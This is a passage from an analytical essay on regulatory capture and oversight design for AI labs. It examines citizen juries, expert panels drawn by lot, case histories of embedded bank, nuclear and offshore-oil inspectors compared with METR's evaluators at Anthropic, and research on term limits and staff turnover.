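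Bagg proposes "citizen oversight juries", each of which would review a single official ruling over a few days or weeks. Service would be compulsory. Advocates for each side would argue the case, and the jurors would decide whether the challengers had met a set burden of proof in showing that officials favored a private interest over a defined public one. If so, the jury could overturn the ruling or send it to judges or experts for review.

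In AI, such a jury might hear a complaint that a government institute had dropped a finding after a lab objected. The jurors would decide only whether the institute had good enough grounds for dropping the finding, not how dangerous the model was. Bagg's argument depends on the task being this narrow, because citizens who had to write AI law would need years of training, and whoever trained them would gain a great deal of influence.

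### Objections to lotteries

Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, doubt that lotteries prevent capture at all. They write mainly about legislatures, but much of their argument also applies to overseers. A politician who trades favors for personal gain may lose the next election, whereas someone chosen by lot will leave office anyway and has less to lose. As in De Chiara and Schwarz's model of inspectors, a trade group known for giving lucrative jobs to former members of the body can influence current members.

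Short service gives members less time to build relationships with interest groups, but it also makes them depend on permanent staff, who know the files and can outwait them. Landa and Pevnick see a similar dilemma in how much power to give a randomly chosen body, since more power makes it a more attractive target for capture, but too little leaves it unable to fix much. Punishing members for misconduct might help, but it would also deter some of the people selected, making those who serve less typical of the public.

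Bagg accepts much of this as a criticism of legislatures. For juries, he replies that a narrow question needs only days of preparation and that the opposing sides can supply most of the information, which leaves staff less room to steer the result. Someone could still try to bribe or threaten a juror, but that is easier to police than the hope of a job, and courts already protect jurors with anonymity and monitoring after the trial.

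I find the reply convincing about jobs, as long as the jurors are ordinary citizens. A lab has no use for most randomly chosen people, and hiring a juror who had just ruled in its favor would look terrible. The dilemma over power is harder to resolve, because a jury that could block the release of a valuable model would be a tempting target even if it sat only briefly.

A lottery also doesn't change the opinions people already hold. A critic in Boston Review's *Lottocracy* asks why people chosen by lot would be any less captured in their views than voters are. Landa and Pevnick expect that energy companies would try to shape public opinion on climate change, and AI companies could do the same on AI risk. Bagg's own main worry is that another body with a veto would obstruct reform. For instance, a lab could appeal every unwelcome ruling to a jury to gain time. Limiting appeals to claims that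 an overseer had been too lenient would prevent this.

### How often judges and juries agree

Trial juries are the closest thing to Bagg's proposal that researchers have studied in detail. The studies provide good evidence on whether ordinary people can follow a difficult case and how much the choice of jurors matters, but much less on how well jurors resist industry influence. Courts keep litigants away from jurors, and many of the studies concern criminal trials with no company involved.

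In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials that juries had heard in the 1950s. The judges agreed with the juries in 78% of the trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the study with 318 trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. It found 75% agreement, counting half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals.

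These figures are less impressive than they sound, because both judges and juries convict most defendants. In the newer data, judges would have convicted 81% of the time and juries 68%. Two deciders who ignored the evidence and convicted at those rates would still agree in about 61% of cases. Judges and juries clearly respond to the same evidence, but they still have plenty of room to differ.

In 19% of trials, the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted, and in 6% the jury convicted when the judge would have acquitted. Eisenberg and colleagues think juries require stronger evidence to convict than judges do, since the complexity of the evidence and the law explained little of the difference. The rate of agreement ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix, though the four courts may send different kinds of cases to trial.

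Judges are an imperfect standard for evaluating juries in technical cases. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, cites a finding that only 7.35% of federal judges majored in science or technology. Agreement between judges and juries therefore shows that jurors mostly decide as the available professional would have, but both may be wrong.

Because of jurors' higher threshold, the wording of the question put to an AI panel would matter. A high threshold favors the lab if the panel has to be convinced that a model is dangerous, but favors the public if it has to be convinced that the model is safe. The higher threshold may apply only where the standard of proof is as strict as in criminal trials, since Hans reports that disagreements between judges and juries are more evenly balanced in civil cases.

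### The luck of the draw

*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010) used 712 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010 to measure how much a verdict can depend on chance. For each trial, software drew a pool of about 27 people, from whom the court and the lawyers selected six jurors and up to two alternates. Fewer than 5% of eligible jurors were Black, so 36% of the pools had no Black members and most of the others had only a few.

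| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

The make-up of the pool was almost unrelated to the charges and the defendant's characteristics, as expected from a random draw, so it probably caused the difference. The seated juries alone can't easily explain a difference this large, because a Black juror served in only 40% of the trials whose pool included one. Anwar and colleagues suggest that some of the rest comes from the lawyers' right to remove a limited number of people without giving a reason. A prosecutor who uses a removal on one person can't use it on another, so even someone who never serves can affect who does.

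The data do not include the strength of the evidence, so they cannot show which verdicts were correct. But the study gives reason to doubt that a lottery will reliably produce neutral panels, since a small panel drawn fairly may still lean one way and the next may lean the other. If labs could remove panel members without giving a reason, they would presumably start with the most skeptical, so an opposing party would need the same right. For an especially important question, an oversight body could present the same evidence to two panels and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the case is close.

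### Jurors and difficult science

*Science in the jury box*, by Hans, Kaye and colleagues, describes an unusually realistic experiment in which 480 people from a Delaware jury pool sat on eight-person mock juries. They watched a videotaped robbery trial in which experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA evidence, which can rule suspects out but can't identify one person. The jurors understood the evidence moderately well, with some mistakes about definitions and inferences. More educated jurors did better.

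A companion article, also called *Science in the Jury Box*, reports that jurors were not overwhelmed when the prosecution told them the test would exclude 99.98% of people, and that their reasoning errors favored the defense more often than the prosecution. *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2006) reports that jurors understood more when they had a simple notebook containing the experts' slides, a glossary and a checklist than when they could only take notes.

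An AI oversight panel would often have to choose between two experts, only one of whom had done sound research. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, gave mock jurors that choice. Individual jurors chose better when cross-examination exposed flaws in the weaker research than when it covered only matters such as the expert's credentials. In group discussion, jurors who already favored the sounder research persuaded more of the others when they also talked about credentials. Talking about credentials helped the sounder side in the experiment, but in a dispute about AI the lab's witness may have the more impressive résumé and the weaker argument.

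Jurors may also recognize good evidence without acting on it. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, participants rated research-based testimony as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect the difference. Expertise would not remove every bias either. Hans describes a study in which people who knew more science were more biased in judging information about climate change.

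Real trials offer a little evidence that jurors do not automatically defer to a large company's scientists. Juries have heard conflicting experts on whether the weed killer Roundup caused plaintiffs' cancer, and Hans notes that some found for the plaintiffs and others for Monsanto, its manufacturer. The cases involve different people with different exposure, so the mixed results don't show that any of these juries made a mistake.

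### Who presents the evidence

American grand juries show what can happen when citizens hear only one side. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 members and decides whether prosecutors have enough evidence to charge someone with a serious crime. No judge or defense lawyer is in the room while the prosecutor presents the evidence and explains the law. In 2010, federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries refused to indict in 11.

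That number exaggerates how readily grand jurors defer to prosecutors. Many of the 162,000 cases never went before a grand jury, prosecutors tend to drop weak cases first, and an indictment requires much less proof than a conviction. Grand jurors can also refuse to approve charges, as several in Washington did in 2025 in cases arising from a federal crackdown on crime. But trial jurors, who come from the same population and hear a defense, acquit far more often than grand jurors refuse to indict.

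An AI panel that heard only from a lab's engineers, or only from the institute whose decision it was reviewing, would have the same weakness as a grand jury. The other side needs an advocate with enough money, technical help and access to contest the evidence, including evidence that the public can't see. Otherwise a company that can't influence the jurors could still win by controlling what they learn. A funded public advocate of the kind Kwak proposed could fill this role.

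Jurors themselves sometimes suspect bias. In *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, most members of two British citizens' juries saw no bias in the proceedings, but a few doubted that the expert witnesses were impartial. One thought the differences in quality between presentations were a deliberate attempt at manipulation, so an honest speaker could lose a jury's trust by presenting badly.

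### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Governments and companies have asked members of the public to deliberate about AI, mostly about broad policy. In November 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit, the nonprofit Connected by Data assembled a People's Panel of 11 people, who attended public events about AI and made recommendations. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss how Europe should handle AI. Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI, run with Stanford University, had about 1,500 participants from four countries.

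None of these groups inspected an unreleased model or could overrule a company. Landa and Pevnick would probably see that as a strength, since they support randomly chosen bodies that inform the public and leave decisions to elected officials. If informed citizens reach a conclusion very different from current policy, officials have to explain the difference, which may be a sign of capture. But organizers can still influence the process. A company that sponsors a forum on its own industry can help choose a question whose likely answers it finds acceptable.

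### Drawing reviewers from a pool of experts

A lottery doesn't have to include everybody. Bagg cites the political theorist Peter Stone, who points out that a random draw excludes good reasons for choosing someone along with bad ones. One remedy is to test candidates for competence first and then draw lots among those who pass. Most historical lotteries used fairly small pools, and the lotteries in late medieval Italian republics still made it harder for factions to manipulate who held office.

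Suppose an institute has vetted fifty experts, ten of whom have ties to a lab, and draws five of them to review a model. The chance that all five are free of ties is:

(40/50) × (39/49) × (38/48) × (37/47) × (36/46) ≈ 0.31

So about 31% of panels have no tied member. Of the 2,118,760 possible panels, 102,252 have three or more tied members, which puts the chance of a tied majority at about 5%. Other pools and panel sizes give quite different results:

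| Tied experts in a pool of fifty | Panel size | No tied member | Tied majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 31% | 5% |
| 10 | 9 | 11% | 1% |
| 20 | 5 | 7% | 31% |
| 25 | 5 | 2.5% | 50% |

A larger panel is less likely to have a majority with ties to AI labs, but more likely to include at least one member who has them. The size of the panel matters less than the make-up of the pool. If half of the qualified experts have ties, as may well be true in parts of AI safety, a fair draw produces a majority with ties half of the time. An institute could do better by excluding only people with ties to the lab under review. If the ten experts with ties were spread evenly over five labs, this would remove only two people from the pool for each draw.

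The lottery also makes it harder to build influence in advance. A lab needs three friendly members for a majority on a permanent panel of five. If the five are instead drawn from a pool of fifty for each review, the lab needs 26 friendly people in the pool for a better than even chance of a majority. This is a real obstacle to bribery, but a weaker one to influence through friendship in such a small field.

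Choosing expert reviewers by lot prevents a lab or a sympathetic official from handpicking them, much as random assignment prevented the handpicking of professional auditors in Gujarat. The reviewers could still hope to work at the lab later. Few lay jurors could expect a job there, but nearly all would need someone to explain the evidence.

An oversight body could use both experts drawn by lot and a lay jury. The experts would examine the model and report their findings, including any disagreements. If someone challenged how an institute had acted on the report, the jury would hear from the experts, the institute, the lab and an opposing advocate, and answer one narrow question. Assembling the jury and hearing the case might take weeks, so this process would suit disputes over past decisions better than tests in the last days before a release.

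## Case histories of supervisors stationed inside the industries they watch

Unlike lay jurors, who serve for a few weeks and barely meet the company, some American supervisors spend years working inside or alongside the companies they oversee. METR's evaluators have begun to work this way at Anthropic. Official inquiries and journalists have looked closely at bank examiners in New York, inspectors who live beside nuclear power plants, and inspectors of oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico.

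### Bank examiners in New York

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, or New York Fed, supervises some of the largest American banks and has stationed examiners inside them. In the late spring of 2009, its president, William Dudley, commissioned a study from David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, as Beim (2014) told the Senate. The report examined what the New York Fed's supervisors should learn from the financial crisis.

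Beim found that examiners were afraid to make mistakes or contradict their superiors, and that managers weakened findings through layers of review, according to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of a ProPublica article. Several people he spoke to thought supervisors had shown the banks "excessive deference." One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers at the New York Fed asked Beim to delete that remark, but he refused, according to another reprint, PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

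The three-week estimate was one person's impression. If it were typical, rotation would be useless, because examiners would be captured before they could learn a large bank. Most of Beim's other findings concern the New York Fed's own hierarchy. A manager who softens every finding weakens an examiner's work even if the examiner has no friends at the bank.

The New York Fed later hired a group of expert examiners, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience helping banks follow the rules. It placed her at Goldman Sachs in November 2011 and dismissed her after seven months. ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed* reports that she sued, claiming her bosses had retaliated against her for refusing to back down from a negative finding about Goldman. A judge threw out the case without deciding who was right, because the facts did not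 fit the law under which she had sued.

Segarra had also secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations at work. On the tapes, the New York Fed's most senior person inside Goldman calls one of the firm's deals "legal but shady," according to This American Life's radio program *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*. A supervisor also advises Segarra on how to talk and act to succeed as an examiner at the New York Fed.

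Her supporters heard the same deference that Beim had described two years earlier. PBS quotes the New York Fed as saying it dismissed her "entirely on performance grounds." Beim remained critical, and Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's ‘intensely deferential' regulatory culture* reports his complaint that employees who spoke out were "frequently hammered down."

The tapes are unusually direct evidence of how supervisors talk, but a small and selective sample. They cover less than 4% of seven months of full-time work, Segarra decided when to record, and journalists decided what to broadcast. The best-known phrase is also ambiguous, because a supervisor who calls a deal legal but shady may be too timid to challenge the bank, or may have correctly concluded that the law gave him no grounds to stop it.

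Rotation would not have helped Segarra, who had just arrived and by her own account was resisting the bank's view. A fixed term might have helped by protecting her from early dismissal, but if the New York Fed's version is true, it would also have protected a poor examiner.

After the tapes became public, Dudley told senators that supervision was stronger than ever. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington began reviewing whether examiners' views were reaching senior staff, according to ProPublica. That was a sensible question, since both Beim and Segarra had described findings that stalled before reaching senior staff.

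Bank regulators also ordinarily move the person who leads supervision of a large bank after about five years. A 2004 law bars senior examiners from taking paid work with a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator, and the Federal Reserve extended the ban to more of its senior staff in 2016. Unlike the general federal restriction on contacting former colleagues, this ban covers taking the job itself. Neither safeguard does much to stop managers from weakening an examiner's finding.

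### Inspectors who live beside nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has about 150 resident inspectors, who have offices at the plants and live nearby. Inspectors previously traveled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at plants, much of it reading records, according to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a 1983 report from GAO, Congress's audit office. A resident can watch a repair as it happens and reach the control room quickly in an emergency.

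Congress soon asked whether inspectors who saw the same plant staff every day would stay objective. The NRC's main answer was to limit how long they could stay at one site, but it has changed the limit repeatedly:

| Period | Limit at one site | Main reason for adopting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1981 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981–1984 | 5 years | High turnover and costly moves |
| 1984–1988 | None | To avoid losing experienced inspectors |
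| 1988–1998 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look, and a supply of experienced staff for other offices |
| 1998–2026 | 7 years | Began as a pilot that would save $1.75 million |
| Since July 2026 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

Each time the NRC raised or dropped the limit, staffing or money was a main reason. None of the changes followed a study that measured objectivity under different limits. In 1981 the agency said that objectivity had not been a problem, but by then no resident had served longer than three years.

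The NRC also left the early limits mostly unenforced. By 1983, it had not forced a single resident to move, because it feared that many would resign. It estimated that the average inspector would lose $7,700 on a move. The annual loss of reactor inspectors had risen from 3.5% to 17% when the NRC began reassigning regional inspectors to plants a few years earlier.

GAO recommended encouraging residents to move between plants, but not requiring it. Residents had told its auditors that they needed one to two years to get to know a plant, and that they began to see patterns in isolated faults only after a couple of years. If it takes two years, an inspector works at full skill for one year of a three-year tour, three years of a five-year tour and eight years of a ten-year tour. GAO also said that the NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem, but acknowledged that the agency's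 tests of objectivity were limited. Canada had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without compulsory moves. Its regulator had not identified any potential cases of lost objectivity, but neither it nor the NRC could have detected a bias that its own managers shared.

In the 1990s, inspectors were leaving long before they reached the five-year limit. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, reports that the share of residents leaving the program each year rose from 11.0% in 1994 to 22.3% in 1997. By November 1997, ordinary residents had been at their current site for an average of 1.4 years and senior residents for 2.1. Some new inspectors went to a plant within six months of being hired and finished qualifying on the job. Many inspectors had barely learned their plants, which was a larger problem than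 friendships formed over five years.

To compensate resident inspectors for the disruption, the NRC paid them three steps above the normal federal scale from 1981, and from 1994 it could offer relocation bonuses of 10–25% of salary. Recruitment remained difficult. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, argued that compelling inspectors to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill, and voted to extend the limit to ten. The commission agreed and told staff to assess the effects later, but only on recruitment and retention (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The assessment may therefore not show whether the longer limit makes inspectors more lenient.

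Seven resident offices fell below 90% of their intended staffing in 2025, an improvement on earlier years (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*).

### The current nuclear rules

The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) limits resident inspectors to a total of ten years at a site, a rule that took effect in July. Promotion to senior resident does not reset the total. Managers should not normally send inspectors back to a plant where they have served, but may do so after at least four years of other assignments if they record their reasons and consider whether the plant's senior management has changed. Inspectors should also stay at least four years before moving on. A successor can arrive up to a year before the outgoing inspector leaves, which helps preserve knowledge of the plant.

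The time limit applies only to an inspector's stay at each site. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, from March 2025, inspectors may remain resident inspectors for their whole careers if their performance is acceptable. An inspector can move from plant to plant without having to look for a job in the industry, which avoids the main danger of a short, nonrenewable term.

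Several less burdensome rules support the limit. Every resident spends at least a week a year inspecting somewhere else. One resident told GAO in 1983 that an inspector who sees only one plant may lose any sense of how clean or well run a plant ought to be. Managers speak with their residents several times a week, visit one of their sites each quarter, and watch each inspector at work at least once a year where practicable. They must also record in the annual review how objective each inspector is. They look for habits such as repeating the plant's claims without checking them. The NRC also counts hostility toward a plant as a loss of objectivity.

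Most plants have at least two resident inspectors, so it is harder for one inspector's friendships to determine the findings. According to an NRC background page, the agency discourages residents from social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to tell managers about any earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors. These rules must be awkward to follow in a small town where the plant is a large employer.

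Even these rules leave loopholes. After a tour at a nuclear plant, one inspector worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving the plant's operator, then became the resident inspector at a neighboring plant run by the same company. Following a complaint, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the posting broke no rule, but that the NRC's guidance was inconsistent. One manual set a seven-year limit, while a 2024 revision to another let managers approve repeat tours at the same facility without a break. The four-year gap in the current rules partly closes that loophole.

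### Davis-Besse and decisions at headquarters

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the pressure. An NRC task force concluded later that year that the damage had been preventable. Resident inspectors had known about boric acid and rust deposits in the plant but had not understood their significance or followed up on them. Other NRC staff had failed to connect those signs with known corrosion problems elsewhere.

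The task force's findings about the residents suggest weak training and poor communication more than friendship. A new inspector might have asked about the rust, or might have understood even less of what it meant. Regular advice from a corrosion specialist would have addressed the problem more directly than a shorter tour.

The clearer sign of undue sympathy for the company came from headquarters. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion.

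Senior officials were also responsible for a more recent lapse. In August 2019, industry representatives met privately with NRC managers and asked them to halt experiments on a type of electrical fire. An NRC manager stopped the tests that same day, and the inspector general found that undocumented contacts with industry had influenced the decision. The NRC later ran the tests under essentially the same procedures, duplicating about $377,000 in costs. The managers in both episodes did not live beside a plant, and the limit on tours did not apply to them.

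### Oil inspectors and their neighbors

Until 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, inspected offshore oil and gas platforms. Its inspectors flew out to the platforms rather than living on them, so they were less embedded at work than resident nuclear inspectors, but many had closer ties to the industry at home. The district manager in Lake Charles, Louisiana, whose remarks about lifelong friendships are cited earlier, told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry."

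Kendall (2010), then the Interior Department's acting inspector general, reported in *Island Operating Company, et. al* on an investigation into the Lake Charles office that began with an anonymous letter. Her investigators interviewed 15 inspectors and supervisors and read hundreds of emails and financial disclosures. They found that inspectors had accepted lunches, hunting and fishing trips, and places in skeet-shooting contests from the companies they regulated. A friend at an oil company flew two inspectors and members of their families to a college football game in Atlanta on a private plane. The tickets cost $70 each, and federal rules limited gifts to $20 at a time.

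One of the inspectors who went described the trip as three friends going to a football game. In a 2006 email, he told an oil-company employee that he accepted gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway." He later denied ever taking a gift in return for neglecting his duties. If the email was accurate, though, his friendships were enough to protect those companies even without gifts.

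Another inspector had worked for Island Operating Company, which runs platforms for their owners, before he joined the MMS in July 2007. He left to rejoin the company 13 months later. He recorded 16 violations in 47 inspections of its platforms before job talks began, and none in four inspections during and after the talks. He certainly had a conflict of interest, but these figures don't establish that he was lenient. At his earlier rate, four inspections would have produced only 1.4 violations on average, and he would have found none about a quarter of the time by chance.

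Firing one supervisor seems to have changed behavior at MMS more than training did. Employees had received ethics training every year, but the gifts continued until January 2007, when the agency fired Don Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans. Howard had accepted about $6,700 in trips and other gifts from a drilling contractor, then improperly signed a letter that seemed important to the contractor's $90 million insurance claim. Several inspectors said they stopped accepting invitations after the Howard investigation. Stricter training and a new regional manager arrived at about the same time, so the firing may not have been the only cause.

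Stopping the gifts did not end the friendships, which Kendall noted had often begun in childhood. Moving an inspector to another district might not have helped much if friends and former colleagues worked along the whole coast. The MMS proposed a two-year waiting period to reduce conflicts of interest among people moving between the industry and the agency. This would weaken loyalty to a recent employer but have little effect on friendships from school.

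Kendall released the findings a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010, and many people linked the two. However, most of the conduct she described was several years old, and her investigation did not connect the Lake Charles inspectors with the disaster. A broader evaluation, the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010), found that inspectors were overwhelmed and poorly trained, had no official procedures for some crucial decisions, and sometimes lacked their supervisors' support in resisting industry pressure, according to a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ). Even inspectors with no friends in the industry would have struggled under those conditions.

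### Comparing the three agencies

| | New York Fed examiners | Nuclear residents | Offshore oil inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on years with one company or site | About five for team leaders | Ten | None reported in the Lake Charles inquiry |
| Legal powers | Inspect banks and demand changes | Inspect plants and take enforcement action | Inspect platforms and cite violations, which can lead to fines |
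| Pay | Set outside the federal scale, but below pay at large banks | Supplement and possible relocation bonus | Modest; one inspector hoped for $65,000 from industry |
| Social distance | Work inside the bank | Live nearby, but should avoid socializing with plant staff | Often childhood friends and former colleagues |
| Backup from headquarters | Layers of review that weakened findings | Frequent contact, visits and a yearly objectivity check | Sometimes too little support against industry pressure |

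Overseers in all three agencies had legal powers, yet investigators found undue deference or improper favors in each. A right of access is therefore not enough to prevent capture. The agencies differed more in how much managers supported their overseers. NRC managers regularly check residents' objectivity, while some examiners and oil inspectors had reason to think that a tough finding would earn them little support.

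These cases can't establish that the NRC's system works because of its time limit, social rules and close supervision. Investigators went to Lake Charles because of a complaint, to the New York Fed because of a financial crisis and to Davis-Besse because a reactor was damaged. They had no comparable reason to study an office where inspectors had equally close friendships but did their jobs well. The MMS had four other districts in the Gulf, and comparing violations among inspectors with many and few local ties could have been much more informative than the emails.

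The agencies also changed several things at once. In 1981, for example, the NRC lengthened tours, raised pay and began putting more inspectors at many sites, so nobody can tell which change helped keep resident inspectors objective or stopped them from leaving. Banks, reactors and oil platforms also fail for many reasons unrelated to inspectors. The reports can show how influence works in practice, but they are poor evidence of how often it occurs or how much a time limit reduces it.

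### Are embedded AI evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic's comparison of METR's team to resident bank examiners is fair as a description of their daily life. Both groups work among the company's staff and are exposed to similar influences. The AI evaluators may be more exposed, given the social ties METR has disclosed.

The legal comparison is much weaker. Banks and nuclear plants cannot lawfully shut out their inspectors, whose authority comes from legislation such as the Atomic Energy Act, which gives the NRC its power to inspect. Segarra lost her post at Goldman because her own employer, the New York Fed, dismissed her, and the Fed could send another examiner the next day. METR is at Anthropic only by agreement, so it could not send anyone if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

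Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors also work for agencies that can act on their findings. The NRC can require repairs or begin enforcement, and a bank regulator can order a bank to change its practices. METR can publish a criticism and hope that Anthropic, its investors or a government responds.

A subtler difference is how the overseers are paid. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, so an overseer can be funded by industry without working for a client. The companies must pay whether or not they like the findings, and they can't switch to a more lenient regulator. Anthropic's payments to Accenture and the free tokens METR receives lack that protection.

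METR is better placed than a bank examiner in one respect, because it can publish its findings, subject to redactions. Bank supervision is mostly confidential. According to ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*, the public had never before been able to hear regulators supervise a powerful bank in real time. Outsiders who worry about an evaluator's friendships can at least examine METR's published reasoning.

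Embedded AI evaluators thus face social pressures similar to those on bank examiners, with far less power to resist the company. A law guaranteeing access would fix their most obvious disadvantage but might not prevent capture. The New York Fed had that kind of authority when one of its supervisors saw capture set in after three weeks.

The NRC's resident inspectors are a more useful model for day-to-day safeguards. METR could adopt several of the NRC's rules without waiting for legislation, such as having someone outside the embedded team review each evaluator's objectivity every year and requiring evaluators to disclose earlier relationships with lab staff. Sending evaluators to another lab for a week each year would be harder. Nuclear plants must admit any NRC inspector, but OpenAI could reasonably object to an evaluator who had spent the previous eleven months reading Anthropic's confidential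 information.

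## Studies of term limits and staff turnover in government

The nuclear regulator kept changing how long its inspectors could stay at one plant, but it never measured what it lost when an experienced inspector had to leave. Researchers have come closer to measuring this kind of loss in American state governments, where term limits force politicians out on a known date, and in Brazilian schools, where many staff lose their posts after an election.

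### State legislatures under term limits

*The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reviews two decades of research on these laws. Twenty-one states adopted term limits in the early 1990s, and 15 still had them in 2011, with limits of six to twelve years. More than 2,200 legislators had reached their limit by 2010. In 1998, newcomers made up 60% of Michigan's lower house.

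*The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) found that as experienced legislators left, governors and the bureaucracy gained power over legislation, while majority party leaders and committee chairs lost it. Term limits had almost no effect on what kind of people won office. These results come from a 2002 questionnaire sent to all 7,430 state legislators, about 40% of whom replied (*2002 State Legislative Survey*, Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2008). The questionnaire measured who legislators thought had influence, which may differ from who actually had it.

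Legislatures are supposed to oversee government agencies. Niemi and Rulison report that legislatures with term limits do less oversight, largely because their members are inexperienced. A new member who wants to question an agency's budget has to rely on officials who have worked on it for years. An evaluator who had just arrived at an AI lab would depend on its engineers in much the same way.

Under term limits, new legislators needed lobbyists more for information but trusted them less, and lobbyists lost long relationships with powerful veterans. Strickland (2023), in *The contingent value of connections*, estimated the value of such relationships by counting the clients of registered lobbyists in five periods between about 1949 and 2009. Lobbyists who were former legislators had roughly 2.6 more clients than other lobbyists. Each extra percentage point of legislative turnover reduced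 this advantage by 0.04 to 0.09 clients, so a rise of 20 points would remove between a third and two thirds of it. Cooling-off periods had no detectable effect on the advantage.

Turnover among AI evaluators could likewise make a former evaluator less useful to a lab as a contact, because fewer of their old colleagues would still work at the oversight body. It would not make their technical skill less useful to the lab.

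Legislatures adapted to term limits by hiring more experienced staff and training new members. Niemi and Rulison found no clear evidence that term limits made laws better or worse, but legislatures became less independent of governors in setting budgets. The loss of experience therefore seems to have hurt their ability to check the executive more than their ability to pass laws. This is discouraging for oversight bodies, which exist to check others.

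### Governors who can and cannot run again

A politician in a final term has no election left to win, but may also have more experience than one who can still run. In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) separated these effects by using data from 1950 to 2000 to study 14 states that switched from allowing governors one term to allowing two.

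First-term governors could not run again before the switch from a one-term to a two-term limit, but could afterwards. Both groups had won one election, so a difference in their performance should reflect the incentive to win re-election. Alt and colleagues also compared governors in their only permitted term with governors in their second and last. Neither group could run again, but the second-term governors had more experience and had already won re-election.

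| Outcome, compared with first-term governors who could not run again | First-term governors who could run again | Second-term governors who could not run again |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | About 5% lower | About 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | About 4% lower | About 3% lower |
| Interest rate on state debt | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 percentage points lower |
| Economic growth per year | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
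| Likely source of the difference | Incentive to win re-election | Experience and selection by voters |

Low spending is a debatable sign of good government. Alt and colleagues use it partly because earlier research found that voters punish governors for rapid increases in taxes and spending. Borrowing costs and growth are more defensible measures, and the results for them support the same conclusion.

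The right-hand column does not show how much governors learn on the job, because voters had already removed some of the weaker governors before a second term. The data cannot separate the effect of that selection from the effect of experience. Better candidates may also have run once two terms were possible, although candidates' previous political experience rose only slightly after the switch.

The study also explains a pattern that the economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case had found. Governors who could not run again taxed and spent more than others, but the difference faded over the decades. In the earlier years, most of these governors were in their only term. Later, more of them were in a second term, and their greater competence offset their weaker incentive. A study that compared AI evaluators near the end of their terms with all other evaluators could likewise find no difference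 because two real effects had cancelled out.

### School staff in Brazil

Brazilian mayors control most primary schools and appoint about 60% of their headmasters. About a third of the teachers work on contracts without job security. A new mayor can therefore replace many headmasters and teachers.

Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, used the 2008 and 2012 elections to study how a change of ruling party affected pupils. They compared towns where the ruling party narrowly lost with towns where it narrowly won, because the outcome of such close races is largely a matter of luck. Comparing all towns that changed their ruling party with all those that did not would be misleading, since voters may throw out a party whose schools are already getting worse.

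According to a 2018 draft of the study, the share of schools with a new headmaster was 28 percentage points higher a year after a change of party, and the share of new teachers was 11 points higher. Test scores were 0.08 standard deviations lower among fourth-graders and 0.05 lower among eighth-graders. Staffing and scores did not change at the towns' other public schools, which the mayor does not control, so a general local problem such as rising crime is an unlikely cause.

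The fall in scores is about a third as large as the gains from some of the most successful education reforms, such as smaller classes. If changes of headmaster caused the whole fall, each change would have lowered scores by roughly 0.18 to 0.29 standard deviations. This estimate is probably too high, because many teachers changed as well.

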